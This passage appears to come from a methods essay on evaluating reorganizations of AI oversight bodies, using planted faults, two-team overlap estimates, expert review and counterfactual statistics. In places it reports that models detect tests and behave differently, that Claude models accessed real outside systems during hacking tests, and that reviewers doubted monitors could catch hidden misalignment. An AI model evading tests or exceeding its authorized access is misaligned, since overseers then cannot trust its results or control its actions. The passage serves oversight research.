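Outsiders can fill in only part of the table. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore don't know what the US government counts as good testing.

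Some secrecy is reasonable. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive measures only with auditors or selected officials, and that governments could combine confidential company reports into industry-wide figures. An industry-wide figure can't show whether one company's reorganization worked, but an auditor who sees that company's own figures could say whether each measure rose or fell without revealing details.

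When nobody will share a measure, the honest entry is "unknown", not a count of tests or reports put in its place.

### What existing scorecards measure

Using a published scorecard may save time, because its criteria have already been chosen. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which describe how each company will manage catastrophic risks. They rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice found on every criterion would score 54%.

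*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers 25 criteria, in five categories, for assessing governments. An evaluator collects a country's laws, strategies, budgets and guidance as they stood on a fixed date and scores the provisions from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). Nobody has yet applied the framework in full. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports results for 24 countries. It rates each country's readiness to govern advanced AI on 22 indicators, using five tiers, from D up to S, for each indicator.

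All three mainly score the commitments in documents or the structures that exist. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well for setting danger thresholds that are too high to catch anything, or for promising outside audits and then hiring weak auditors. It can also break its promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Conversely, a company with careful practices but a thin document scores badly. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly say their method could underrate a government institution that works well without detailed published rules.

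The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the framework study, but Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of company practices.

Creating or restructuring a body can also raise the score directly, which is a worse problem for judging a reorganization. In the framework study, governance (who decides, who advises, who audits) makes up a quarter of the total score. A company at the median in all four parts of the study would score 18.5%. If it rewrote its framework to match the best existing governance provisions, its governance score would rise from 20% to 75% and its total to about 32%, close to the two leaders, without its running any extra model tests.

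Prabhakar and colleagues' method gives the top score on one item for setting up a dedicated oversight body with a broad, clear mandate. A country that goes from no such body to an ideal one gains four points on that item, and so one point on "institutional capacity", which is the average of four items. With the default weights, its overall score rises by only about 0.03 on the five-point scale. Setting up the body therefore has a negligible effect on the total but a large effect on the sub-score that someone defending the body would quote.

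On the World Internet Conference's indicator for coordination and regulation, a country can move from D to C just by founding an AI safety institute, so that rise is not independent evidence that oversight improved. Tiers above C partly guard against this problem by requiring outputs, such as enforcement decisions or records of meetings. But a country can qualify for the second-highest tier without an institute, so it could close one and keep its tier.

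One indicator in the readiness assessment comes closer to measuring performance because it includes a check on whether public records show that officials adopted an audit's recommendations or took corrective action. But the audits concern the government's own use of AI. The answer is also only yes or no, so it can't be used to calculate an adoption rate.

The assessment's results also suggest that countries can be much further along in setting up oversight structures than in making them work. In the assessment, more than half the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for coordination and dedicated regulators, but only about a quarter had them for reporting AI incidents. Many of these countries may have an authority that would not reliably hear about a problem.

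Scorecards are still useful for filling in the before-and-after record, and Prabhakar and colleagues' scoring rules are worth borrowing for this. The rules fix the set of documents before anyone scores it and distinguish "we looked and it isn't there" from "we couldn't tell". Under them, two people also score separately and record how far they agree before discussing their differences.

### When a measure becomes a target

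Once people's budgets or reputations depend on a measure, they find ways to score better on it without improving what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy. It doesn't require dishonesty. If an institute has a target of testing 80% of major models, its managers will reasonably cut the time spent on each one. If a company promises to fix every "serious" problem within 30 days, its staff may start to see the hard ones as "moderate".

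AI already shows several signs of this. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results voluntarily and leave out weak ones. They warn that developers could train models on the tests, and that some models can detect a test and behave differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for the sake of reputation.

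Tests can also stop being useful without anyone gaming them. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so those tests could no longer show whether a later model was more dangerous. If testers keep using a test like that, flat scores may mean only that the test can't measure any higher.

For reorganizations, the distortion usually makes the change look better than it was. The baseline figures date from before anyone knew the measure would matter, while the later ones come from managers who know exactly what the evaluator will look at. A comparison can therefore show an improvement even if the work is the same, and this effect is likely to be bigger the more publicly the reorganizers announce a target.

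The evaluator can make cheating harder by pairing each measure with another that gets worse if people cheat on the first. For example, the share of models tested can be paired with days spent per model, and time to correction with whether the fixes hold. The evaluator can also have an outsider re-rate a mixed sample of old and new case files, with the dates hidden, to check whether the standard for "serious" has drifted. Including a measure that nobody had announced as a target also helps. None of these checks works perfectly, but manipulating both a pair of measures and a blind re-rating takes considerably more work than manipulating one number.

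### Why not average them?

Averaging the steps of oversight into a single score can hide a decline, because a strong step raises the average but can't make up for a weak one in practice. Suppose a body has access to 50% of the models that matter, and developers act on 60% of its warnings. After a reorganization, it has access to all the models, but developers act on only 10% of its warnings. The average is 55% both times, but if every other step works perfectly, the share of problems that lead to action has fallen from 30% (0.5 × 0.6) to 10% (1.0 × 0.1).

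Multiplying the success rates of all the steps would be better in principle, but evaluators rarely have a rate for detection or judgement. Days of access and staff retention aren't success rates. Any formula that combines such measures needs weights, and someone who picks the weights after seeing the figures can often determine the verdict. Prabhakar and colleagues calculate a total, but they tell readers to start from the category results and require evaluators to declare any special weights before scoring. The World Internet Conference publishes no totals or rankings.

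A verdict can rate each step separately as better, worse, no clear change or unknown. In an invented case, it might read: "Access improved, from 40% to 55% of major models. Detection is unknown. Judgement shows no clear change. Action got worse, with developers adopting three of ten serious recommendations, down from seven. Correction shows no clear change." If at least one step improved, none got worse and none is unknown, the measures point to better oversight overall under any sensible weighting. If some steps improved and others got worse, the overall answer depends on how much each step matters for the risks in question, and the evaluator should argue openly for the weighting they chose.

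## Testing directly how much an oversight body catches

An oversight body's files list only the problems it found, so the evaluator's verdict on detection stays "unknown" unless someone tests the body itself. An evaluator can plant faults and count how many the body finds, compare what two teams find in the same model, or ask outside experts to check the body's work. All of these take more resources than counting reports, and planting faults works best if it starts before the reorganization.

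### Planted problems

In a planted-problem test, someone who knows the answers slips models or case files with known faults into the staff's normal work. A faulty model could be one that engineers have trained to misbehave only in certain situations. A faulty case file could contain results that show a dangerous capability, with a summary that understates it. Case files are much easier to make, but they test only whether staff spot a problem in results they are given, not whether they would have run the right test. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are planted.

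Suppose the body finds 12 of 20 planted faults before a reorganization, and 16 of 20 new ones of similar difficulty afterwards. Its detection rate on these cases has risen from 60% to 80%, which looks like a clear success. But with so few cases, luck matters a great deal. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the difference between the two rates, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points

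A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 28 points, either side of the result, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 48. This result doesn't establish that detection improved or that the reorganization failed. The right entry is "no clear change", with the interval beside it.

To detect a real 20-point gain reliably, the evaluator needs about 80 cases in each round. "Reliably" here means a four-in-five chance that the interval will exclude zero. The calculation is:

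(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 78

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. Detecting a smaller gain takes far more cases, about 350 per round for a rise from 60% to 70%. Few bodies could afford to build 80 faulty models, let alone 350, so most would have to use case files for a test of this size.

Giving staff the same 20 cases before and after the reorganization would remove differences in difficulty, but some staff might remember the answers. If they found the same 12 faults again plus four new ones, the improvement could also still be due to chance. Even if the body hadn't changed, and each of the four changed results was equally likely to be better or worse, all four would go the same way one time in eight. It would be better to prepare 160 cases in advance, split them at random, use one half before the reorganization, and lock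 the other half away until afterward.

After a reorganization, comparing the old and new bodies on the old body's closed cases is unfair to the new body if the known faults in those files are mostly the ones the old body found. The old body would then score close to 100% because of how the evaluator chose the cases.

The test also needs cases with nothing wrong in them, because a body that flags every case will catch every fault. Suppose each round includes 20 clean cases alongside the 20 faulty ones. Before the change, staff flag 12 of the faulty cases and two of the clean ones. Afterwards they flag 16 of the faulty cases and six of the clean ones. They are right about 30 of the 40 cases both times, so the extra catches may only mean that staff now flag cases more readily. That could still be an improvement, since missing a dangerous flaw is usually worse than chasing a false alarm, but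 a memo telling staff to flag more cases could have had the same effect without a reorganization.

Planted faults are also limited to those their designer can think of. If real faults are subtler, the body's true detection rate is lower than its score. The comparison between the two rounds is less affected, as long as the mix of faults stays the same and nobody coaches the staff. Someone outside the body should therefore design the cases and hold the answer key.

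### Two teams and one model

An evaluator can also, without planting faults, have two teams examine the same model without talking to each other and then check how far their findings overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 30 problems and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 problems, so it seems to catch about 40% of what is there. If its 24 findings are 40% of the total, the total is 60:

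30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different problems, which leaves about 18 that both missed. Team A's detection rate is about 50% and the combined rate is 70%. If team A is the oversight body and team B is an outside team, repeating the exercise after a reorganization gives a second estimate of the body's detection rate to compare with the 50%. Chance also affects these estimates, and with an overlap this small, a standard 95% interval for the total number of problems runs from roughly 50 to 85.

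The method assumes that the teams find problems independently, meaning that team B is no more likely to find a problem because team A found it. This is rarely quite true. Some problems are easier for everyone to find, and teams that read the same papers and use the same tools tend to find the same ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the body looks better than it is. In an extreme case, the model has 100 problems, and 40 of them need a method that neither team uses. The teams' results could be the same as before, and the formula would still give an estimated total of 60, but the number missed by both teams would be 58 instead of 18.

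The estimate will instead be too high if team A concentrates on hacking and team B on biology, because they will have few findings in common. The same happens if the evaluator fails to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same problem. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimated total from 60 to 80. For judging a reorganization, it is safest to choose a second team whose methods differ from the body's, and to keep that team's methods and the matching rules the same in both rounds.

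Anthropic's search for incidents in its own hacking tests shows how reassuring the formula can look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during these tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models and their risks, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

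If the first scan and the widest one count as two teams, they found three and four incidents, with three in common. The formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents in total, which would mean that none remain to be found. However, the scans were not independent, because the same company ran both, already knew about all four incidents when it designed the widest scan, and relied on AI for much of the searching in each. The widest scan would also have missed any incident that left none of the signs of internet access it looked for. It is still good evidence, mainly because it covered so much more material. The first scan missed the fourth incident because that incident's transcripts were not among the 141,000 searched, so reading those more carefully would not have found it.

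### Outside expert review

Experts can also judge things that are hard to plant or count, such as whether an argument for a model's safety holds together. METR did this in October 2026 for part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) was low. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment it knew about.

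Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. That conclusion may not hold for the next model, which could be more capable. They also judged the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its assessment methods would detect a higher risk.

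The last point matters most for detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thinks the two are equally likely should, after reading "low risk", still put the chance of high risk at 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. That is only slightly below the initial 50%, even if the assessment's conclusion is correct. METR (2026) had raised a similar issue in March, when its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report concerned the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to detect misalignment that was present.

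The October reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version alone would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it on the internal report alone, whereas METR's staff tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents directly. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed before publication. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can stop publication may write more cautiously from the start.

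An expert can agree with a conclusion and still find fault with the work behind it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticized the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. An evaluator who recorded only that METR agreed would have missed nearly everything the review revealed about the quality of Anthropic's assessment.

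METR had much more access for its next review of this kind, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other reviewers should publish a similar table so that readers can see how much they are taking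 on trust.

Changes in access also make it hard to compare reviews from before and after a reorganization. Reviewers who read one document the first time and internal data the second will probably find more faults the second time, making the new body look worse than the old one. It is better to have the same people review a mixed set of files from both periods, on the same terms. They can count the serious problems the body missed in each period, which gives an error rate as well as an opinion. It also helps to review several companies at once, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one of them later reorganized its safety staff, the others could be used for comparison.

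### Federal and private airport screeners

In a public-sector parallel, American officials compared detection under two ways of organizing airport security. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made screening a federal job, but let airports ask for private screeners instead. TSA approves the contractors and pays for screening at both kinds of airport, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, which covers the contracting programme TSA set up in 2004.

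An earlier GAO publication from 2004 with the same main title, *Aviation Security*, described covert tests by TSA's internal affairs office, in which undercover agents tried to get threat objects past screeners. Private and federal screeners generally performed similarly, and both had weaknesses. GAO warned that the results could not be generalized, even to the airports tested, and that there was little other data for comparing the two groups.

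GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) examined the question again using more measures. Defense Daily reported that airports with private screeners beat the average for their airport category in about half of the comparisons on one detection measure. That is roughly what one would expect if the screeners' employer made no difference. Private screeners were also sometimes above and sometimes below the national average on the other measures.

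Comparing airports within the same category makes sense because large and small airports have different passengers and equipment. But airports had to apply for private screeners, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The comparison also has no baseline from before 2001, so it can't show whether the federal takeover itself improved detection. The similar results are less surprising given that private contractors had "little flexibility to implement innovative approaches", according to the 2004 publication's subtitle. If both groups work in much the same way, changing their employer may have little effect on what they detect. The same could be true of an AI testing team that moves to another department but keeps its staff, tools and access.

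The comparison was hard to sustain. In 2014, GAO reported that TSA had not planned to repeat its analyses of private and federal screeners. TSA relied on general monitoring of all airports, which did not summarize results for the private programme as a whole or across years. GAO had recommended regular comparisons, and TSA agreed. In 2016, GAO found that between 2009 and 2014 some airports had not reported required data on how well screeners identified prohibited items. TSA had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable. The public version of a 2019 GAO report omits the covert test results because they are classified or sensitive.

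The TSA had hundreds of airports to compare and the authority to run covert tests, and it still struggled to produce detection figures that anyone could track over time. An AI institute that tests a few dozen models will find this harder. Before a reorganization, it can at least decide who will run the same test every year, and who outside the institute will see the results if the public can't.

### Disasters that haven't happened

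The absence of a catastrophe since a reorganization is weak evidence that oversight improved, because catastrophes are rare. If each model release carries the same independent risk p of a catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% as long as p is no more than about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Thirty releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of about 10% (3/30) per release, which almost anyone would find unacceptable. The 10% is an upper limit, and the true risk could be one in a million. But showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean releases, and below 0.1% about 3,000. These figures also assume that the releases are alike. If each model is more capable than the last, a clean record with older models is weaker evidence about the next one.

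A clean record is even less useful for comparing two bodies. Suppose a reorganization halves the risk of a catastrophe, from 2% per release to 1%. The chance of getting through 30 releases without one rises from 55% to 74%. Either body would probably have a clean record, so a clean run after the reorganization is weak evidence that the risk fell.

The rule of three also applies to planted problems. A body that finds all 20 of them could still be missing up to about 14% of similar problems (the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few cases). But the evaluator can plant more problems next month to get a more precise estimate, without waiting for more catastrophes.

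Near misses, such as Anthropic's four incidents, are more common than disasters, so counting them can reveal a change sooner. But the number found depends on how hard people look, so an evaluator comparing near misses before and after a reorganization should search both periods in the same way.

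## Estimating what would have happened without the reorganization

To isolate the effect of a reorganization, the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, which is the value the measure would have had without it. The usual shortcut of using the value from just before the reorganization assumes that nothing else would have changed the measure, which is rarely believable for an AI oversight body.

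### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments and companies tend to reorganize an oversight body after an unusually bad year. Suppose a body misses an average of 10 serious problems a year that later come to light, and the number varies by luck. One year it misses 15, and a reorganization follows. If the body works only as well as before, the expected number for the next year is still 10, which looks like a one-third improvement even though the reorganization did not cause it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the misses occur independently, a year with 15 or more happens about once every 12 years, and the following year has a 92% chance of having fewer than 15 even if the reorganization has no effect.

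Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) examines a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor ordered severe penalties for speeding. The next year 284 people died, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell plotted a longer series and found drops almost as large in years without a crackdown. The record year had probably prompted the crackdown, so at least part of the fall would have happened anyway. Campbell noted that an administrator who needs a good result, valid or not, can get one by starting a reform after "the very worst year".

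The simplest protection is to use the average of several earlier years as the baseline. That average will be a little too high if it includes the bad year and a little too low if it doesn't, so both versions are worth reporting.

Disruption during the transition can make a reorganization look worse or better than it is. Staff spend weeks on new job descriptions, and posts stay empty. Suppose the body's misses rise from 10 to 14 in the transition year and return to 10 the year after. An evaluator who stops after the transition year will conclude that the reorganization made oversight permanently worse. One who uses the transition year as the baseline will credit the reorganization with four fewer misses, when only the disruption ended. The reorganization did cause the four extra misses, so the evaluator should report them, but separately from its lasting effect.

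People also react before the official date, by leaving early or putting off hard cases for their successors. If this pushes misses from 10 to 13 in the last year before the change, a later return to 10 looks like progress. Abadie (2021), who helped develop one of the methods below, advises evaluators who see signs of early reactions to backdate the change to before anyone could have reacted to it.

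A reorganization often brings new leaders and new money, and before-and-after figures can't separate their effects from those of the new structure. New leaders may also change how the body keeps its statistics. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, he also reformed the record-keeping, which made reported petty thefts rise sharply, as he had warned it would. Reported homicides hardly changed, presumably because they are harder to leave unrecorded. An AI oversight body that adopts a new definition of "serious" should keep applying the old one as well for at least a year.

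Meanwhile, AI systems keep getting more capable. That gives testers more dangerous abilities to look for and may make problems harder to find, so an oversight body can miss more each year even as its work improves. But testers also use AI, and better tools could raise a body's detection rate without any reorganization. Without more evidence, an evaluator can't tell whether these changes make the reorganization look better or worse than it was.

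### Interrupted time series

If the body has kept figures for long enough, the evaluator can extend the old trend past the date of the reorganization and measure how far the new figures depart from it. This is an interrupted time series. A 2020 correction by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini to their tutorial on the method gives the standard equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the measure, T is time, and T₀ is when the reorganization took effect. X is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the trend before the change. β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the reorganization, and β₃ is the change in slope from then on. (The subtraction of T₀ is easy to forget. Without it, β₂ would measure the gap between the two lines at time zero, possibly years before the reorganization.)

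Suppose a body's reports take 20 days at the start and one day longer each quarter as the models become more complicated. A reorganization in quarter 12 cuts three days at once and then half a day more each quarter. On the old trend, reports would have taken 20 + 16 = 36 days in quarter 16. With the reorganization they take 36 − 3 − (0.5 × 4) = 31 days, so the estimated effect is a reduction of five days. A before-and-after comparison would show no effect, because reports also took 31 days in quarter 11, just before the change.

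The estimate depends on the old trend continuing and on nothing else having happened at about the same time. The method also needs a clear start date. In the original tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential to state beforehand what shape of effect to expect, such as a sudden drop or a gradual decline, and that this step is often omitted. An evaluator who waits to see the data can usually find some shape that fits. Gradual changes are the hardest to judge because they look much like other slow trends.

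Regression to the mean can still distort the estimate when the baseline is short. Suppose a body missed 10, 10, 10 and then 15 problems in the four years before a reorganization. A straight line fitted to those figures slopes upward and predicts 15 for the fifth year. If the body then misses 10, the estimate shows a false improvement of five, the same error as in the naive comparison. With nine years at 10 before the year of 15, the line predicts 12, and the false improvement shrinks to two.

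Most AI oversight bodies don't have nine years of data. One that opened in late 2023 and was reorganized in early 2025 has about five quarters of baseline data. Monthly figures would give more points, but *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), part of the UK government's guidance on evaluation, warns that analysts must allow for seasonal patterns and for each figure's tendency to resemble the one before. Fifteen monthly figures therefore usually contain less information than fifteen independent ones would.

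### Difference-in-differences

A comparator, a similar body that nobody reorganized, can reveal how much a measure would have moved anyway. The evaluator subtracts its change from the change at the reorganized body:

effect = (reorganized body after − before) − (comparator after − before)

Suppose reporting time, the number of days from the end of a test until the report reaches someone who can act on it, falls from 40 to 30 at the reorganized body. Over the same period it falls from 38 to 33 at the comparator. The estimate is:

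(30 − 40) − (33 − 38) = −10 − (−5) = −5

The reorganization saved five days, not ten. The other five would probably have come anyway, perhaps because both bodies got the same drafting software.

This reasoning assumes that, without the reorganization, the measure would have changed by the same amount at both bodies. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two bodies may start at different levels, as long as whatever makes them different affects both periods equally. The method also assumes that the reorganization had no effect before it began, so early departures can distort this estimate too.

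Evaluators can't directly check whether the two bodies' trends would have stayed parallel without the reorganization, so they usually check whether the trends were parallel before it. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have too little data to detect a difference, so finding no significant difference proves little. Evaluators who proceed only after such a result can also distort their findings.

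A stricter approach requires the evaluator to show that any earlier difference in trends was too small to matter. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) provides tests of this kind and applies them to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. The results cast doubt on the effects that others had estimated from those data, because differences in trends that the traditional tests missed could have produced those estimates.

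Evaluators can also allow the assumption to be wrong by a limited amount. Suppose the estimated saving is five days, and in the years before the reorganization, the yearly changes at the two bodies never differed by more than three days. If the trends would have diverged by no more than that in the year of the reorganization, the true saving is between two and eight days. If the earlier differences had reached six days, the range would run from a saving of 11 days to a loss of one, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the reorganization helped. I would trust a range like this more than the five-day estimate alone.

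If the data go back far enough, the evaluator can rank the latest difference against the earlier ones, as de Chaisemartin (2026) proposes in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*. For each past quarter, the evaluator calculates the size of the difference between the two bodies' changes in the measure, ignoring the sign. If the difference in the quarter of the reorganization is the largest of 20, luck alone would produce that about one time in 20. This test doesn't need parallel trends. If reporting time at the reorganized body had always fallen by four days more per quarter than at the comparator, a difference of five days would rightly look unremarkable. But the typical size of the differences has to stay stable, which is doubtful if AI progress makes every measure more erratic. The evaluator also needs about five years of data to get 20 differences.

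A comparator doesn't remove regression to the mean either. If misses at the reorganized body go from 15 back to their usual 10 while the comparator's stay at 10, the formula gives a reduction of five even if the reorganization had no effect. Evaluators of job training face a version of this problem, because people often enrol after their earnings have dipped. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* used data from a large social experiment to establish what participants would have earned without the training, and found that both before-and-after and difference-in-differences estimates failed. The comparison is safer if its "before" period covers several years, or if the comparator had a similarly bad year and nobody reorganized it.

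The comparator must also be unaffected by the reorganization. If the reorganized body's best testers leave for the comparator, the formula counts the move twice, because it weakens the first body and strengthens the second. The US centre and the British institute, an obvious comparator for it, have both tested OpenAI's products, so a finding by one could affect what is left for the other to find.

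Campbell took a more favourable view of the crackdown after comparing Connecticut with four other states. Their death rates also fell in 1956, so part of Connecticut's drop had shared causes. But Connecticut's rate kept falling faster than theirs through 1959. Regression to the mean could explain one better year much more easily than four, and he concluded that the crackdown had some effect.

### Synthetic control

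When no single comparator is similar enough to the reorganized body, a weighted average of several may be. In the synthetic control method, the evaluator chooses weights that are never negative and add up to one, so that the average matches the reorganized body as closely as possible before the reorganization. The evaluator then keeps those weights fixed.

Suppose reporting time before the change is 40 days at the reorganized body, 46 at body A and 36 at body B. Weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B match the reorganized body's time, since 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 36 = 40. After the change, A takes 41 days and B takes 32, so the same weights give an estimate of 35.6 days without the reorganization. The reorganized body takes 30 days, so the estimated saving is 5.6 days. A single figure is too easy to match for the match to be strong evidence, so in a real study the weighted average would have to track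 the reorganized body through many earlier periods.

The weights show readers what the counterfactual consists of. Abadie and two colleagues estimated how German reunification affected West Germany's economy by comparing it with a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. Someone who knows these countries can object that reunification may have hurt Austria too, but would find it much harder to object usefully to a regression coefficient.

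Abadie also says the method is unsuitable if a comparator underwent a similar change during the study, or if the effect is no bigger than the measure's normal swings and so can't be distinguished from them. The evaluator should also not use the method if no mixture of comparators matches the reorganized body. For example, if that body had always been slower than every comparator, no average of the comparators' times could be as long as its own.

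### The limit set by small numbers

Evaluators usually run a placebo test to judge whether a synthetic-control estimate could be due to chance. They pretend that each comparator in turn was the one reorganized, build a mixture for it from the other bodies, and calculate the "effect" of a reorganization that never took place. The p-value is the share of all the bodies, including the reorganized one, whose estimate is at least as large as the reorganized body's.

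With one reorganized body and ten comparators, there are 11 estimates. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the estimate for the reorganized body is by far the largest. The test can't reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however many days the reorganization saved. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 comparators. A well-known study of California's tobacco-control programme used 38 other states as comparators and found the lowest possible p-value, 1/39, or 0.026.

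Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, refine the placebo test for small groups by leaving out two bodies at a time, which produces many more estimates to compare. The refined test can detect effects that the ordinary one can't. In their simulations, it also produced fewer false alarms than the theory allows. But with 11 bodies and a threshold of 0.05, the proven limit on false alarms for any given set of data is still 1 in 11.

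Placebo tests also assume that each body was equally likely to be reorganized, which is hard to believe when a scandal prompted the change. The meaning of a placebo may also be unclear. Abadie points out that a placebo test for German reunification would have France reunify, though it has no country to reunify with.

A p-value of 0.09 doesn't mean the reorganization failed. The evaluator should publish all 11 estimates. If the estimates for the ten comparators lie between −2 and 3 days, an estimate of −12 for the reorganized body is reasonably strong evidence of an effect, and −4 is weak evidence. For AI oversight bodies, finding ten decent comparators may be the bigger problem, since few institutions do the same work with similar access.

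### Tracing causes in a single case

When there are too few figures or comparators, the evaluator can use process tracing to look for evidence of how the result came about. The evaluator writes down a claim about what caused the outcome, along with the rival explanations, and asks what traces each would have left. Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the others.

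Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 50% chance to the claim that a new reporting line got a serious flaw fixed sooner. The table shows the four standard tests of evidence, with invented but plausible probabilities.

| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true / false | Belief in the claim if found | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Staff say that decisions feel faster | 60% / 40% | 60% | 40% |
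| Hoop | The report reached the new superior before work on the fix began | 95% / 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | A dated message shows the new superior overruling a manager who wanted to wait | 30% / 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | The report went down both the old and new routes, and was still stuck on the old one when the new superior ordered the fix | 95% / 5% | 95% | 5% |

The beliefs are calculated with Bayes' theorem. Finding the smoking gun, for example, gives 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. A claim has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing adds little support. Finding a smoking gun strengthens the claim a lot, while failing to find one weakens it only a little, because most superiors don't put such things in writing. Doubly decisive evidence would almost settle whether the claim is true, but BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that evaluators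 rarely have it.

The labels can make evidence sound stronger than it is. Mahoney, a political scientist, points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests if there is real doubt about what the evidence implies. For example, the new superior's message is much less convincing if they wrote it knowing that an evaluator would read it. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evaluator has seen the files where it would have been.

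### Following one decision through both structures

Process tracing is easiest to apply to a single decision. The evaluator picks one finding from before the reorganization and a similar one from after it, and follows each from the test to the decision. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group describes a suitable procedure. The evaluator lists what happened, works out how each activity could have contributed to the result, and divides the story into episodes in which one actor deals with another, which in an oversight body are mostly handovers.

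At each handover, the evaluator records the date, who passed what to whom, what the recipient could have done with it, and what the recipient did. Here is how many days each stage took in an invented case that matches the earlier example.

| Stage | Old structure | New structure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers write the report | 12 | 8 | They got new drafting software |
| A colleague reviews it | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
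| Another department clears it | 18 | 12 | The reorganization removed one of two sign-offs |
| The official receives it | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Total | 40 | 30 | |

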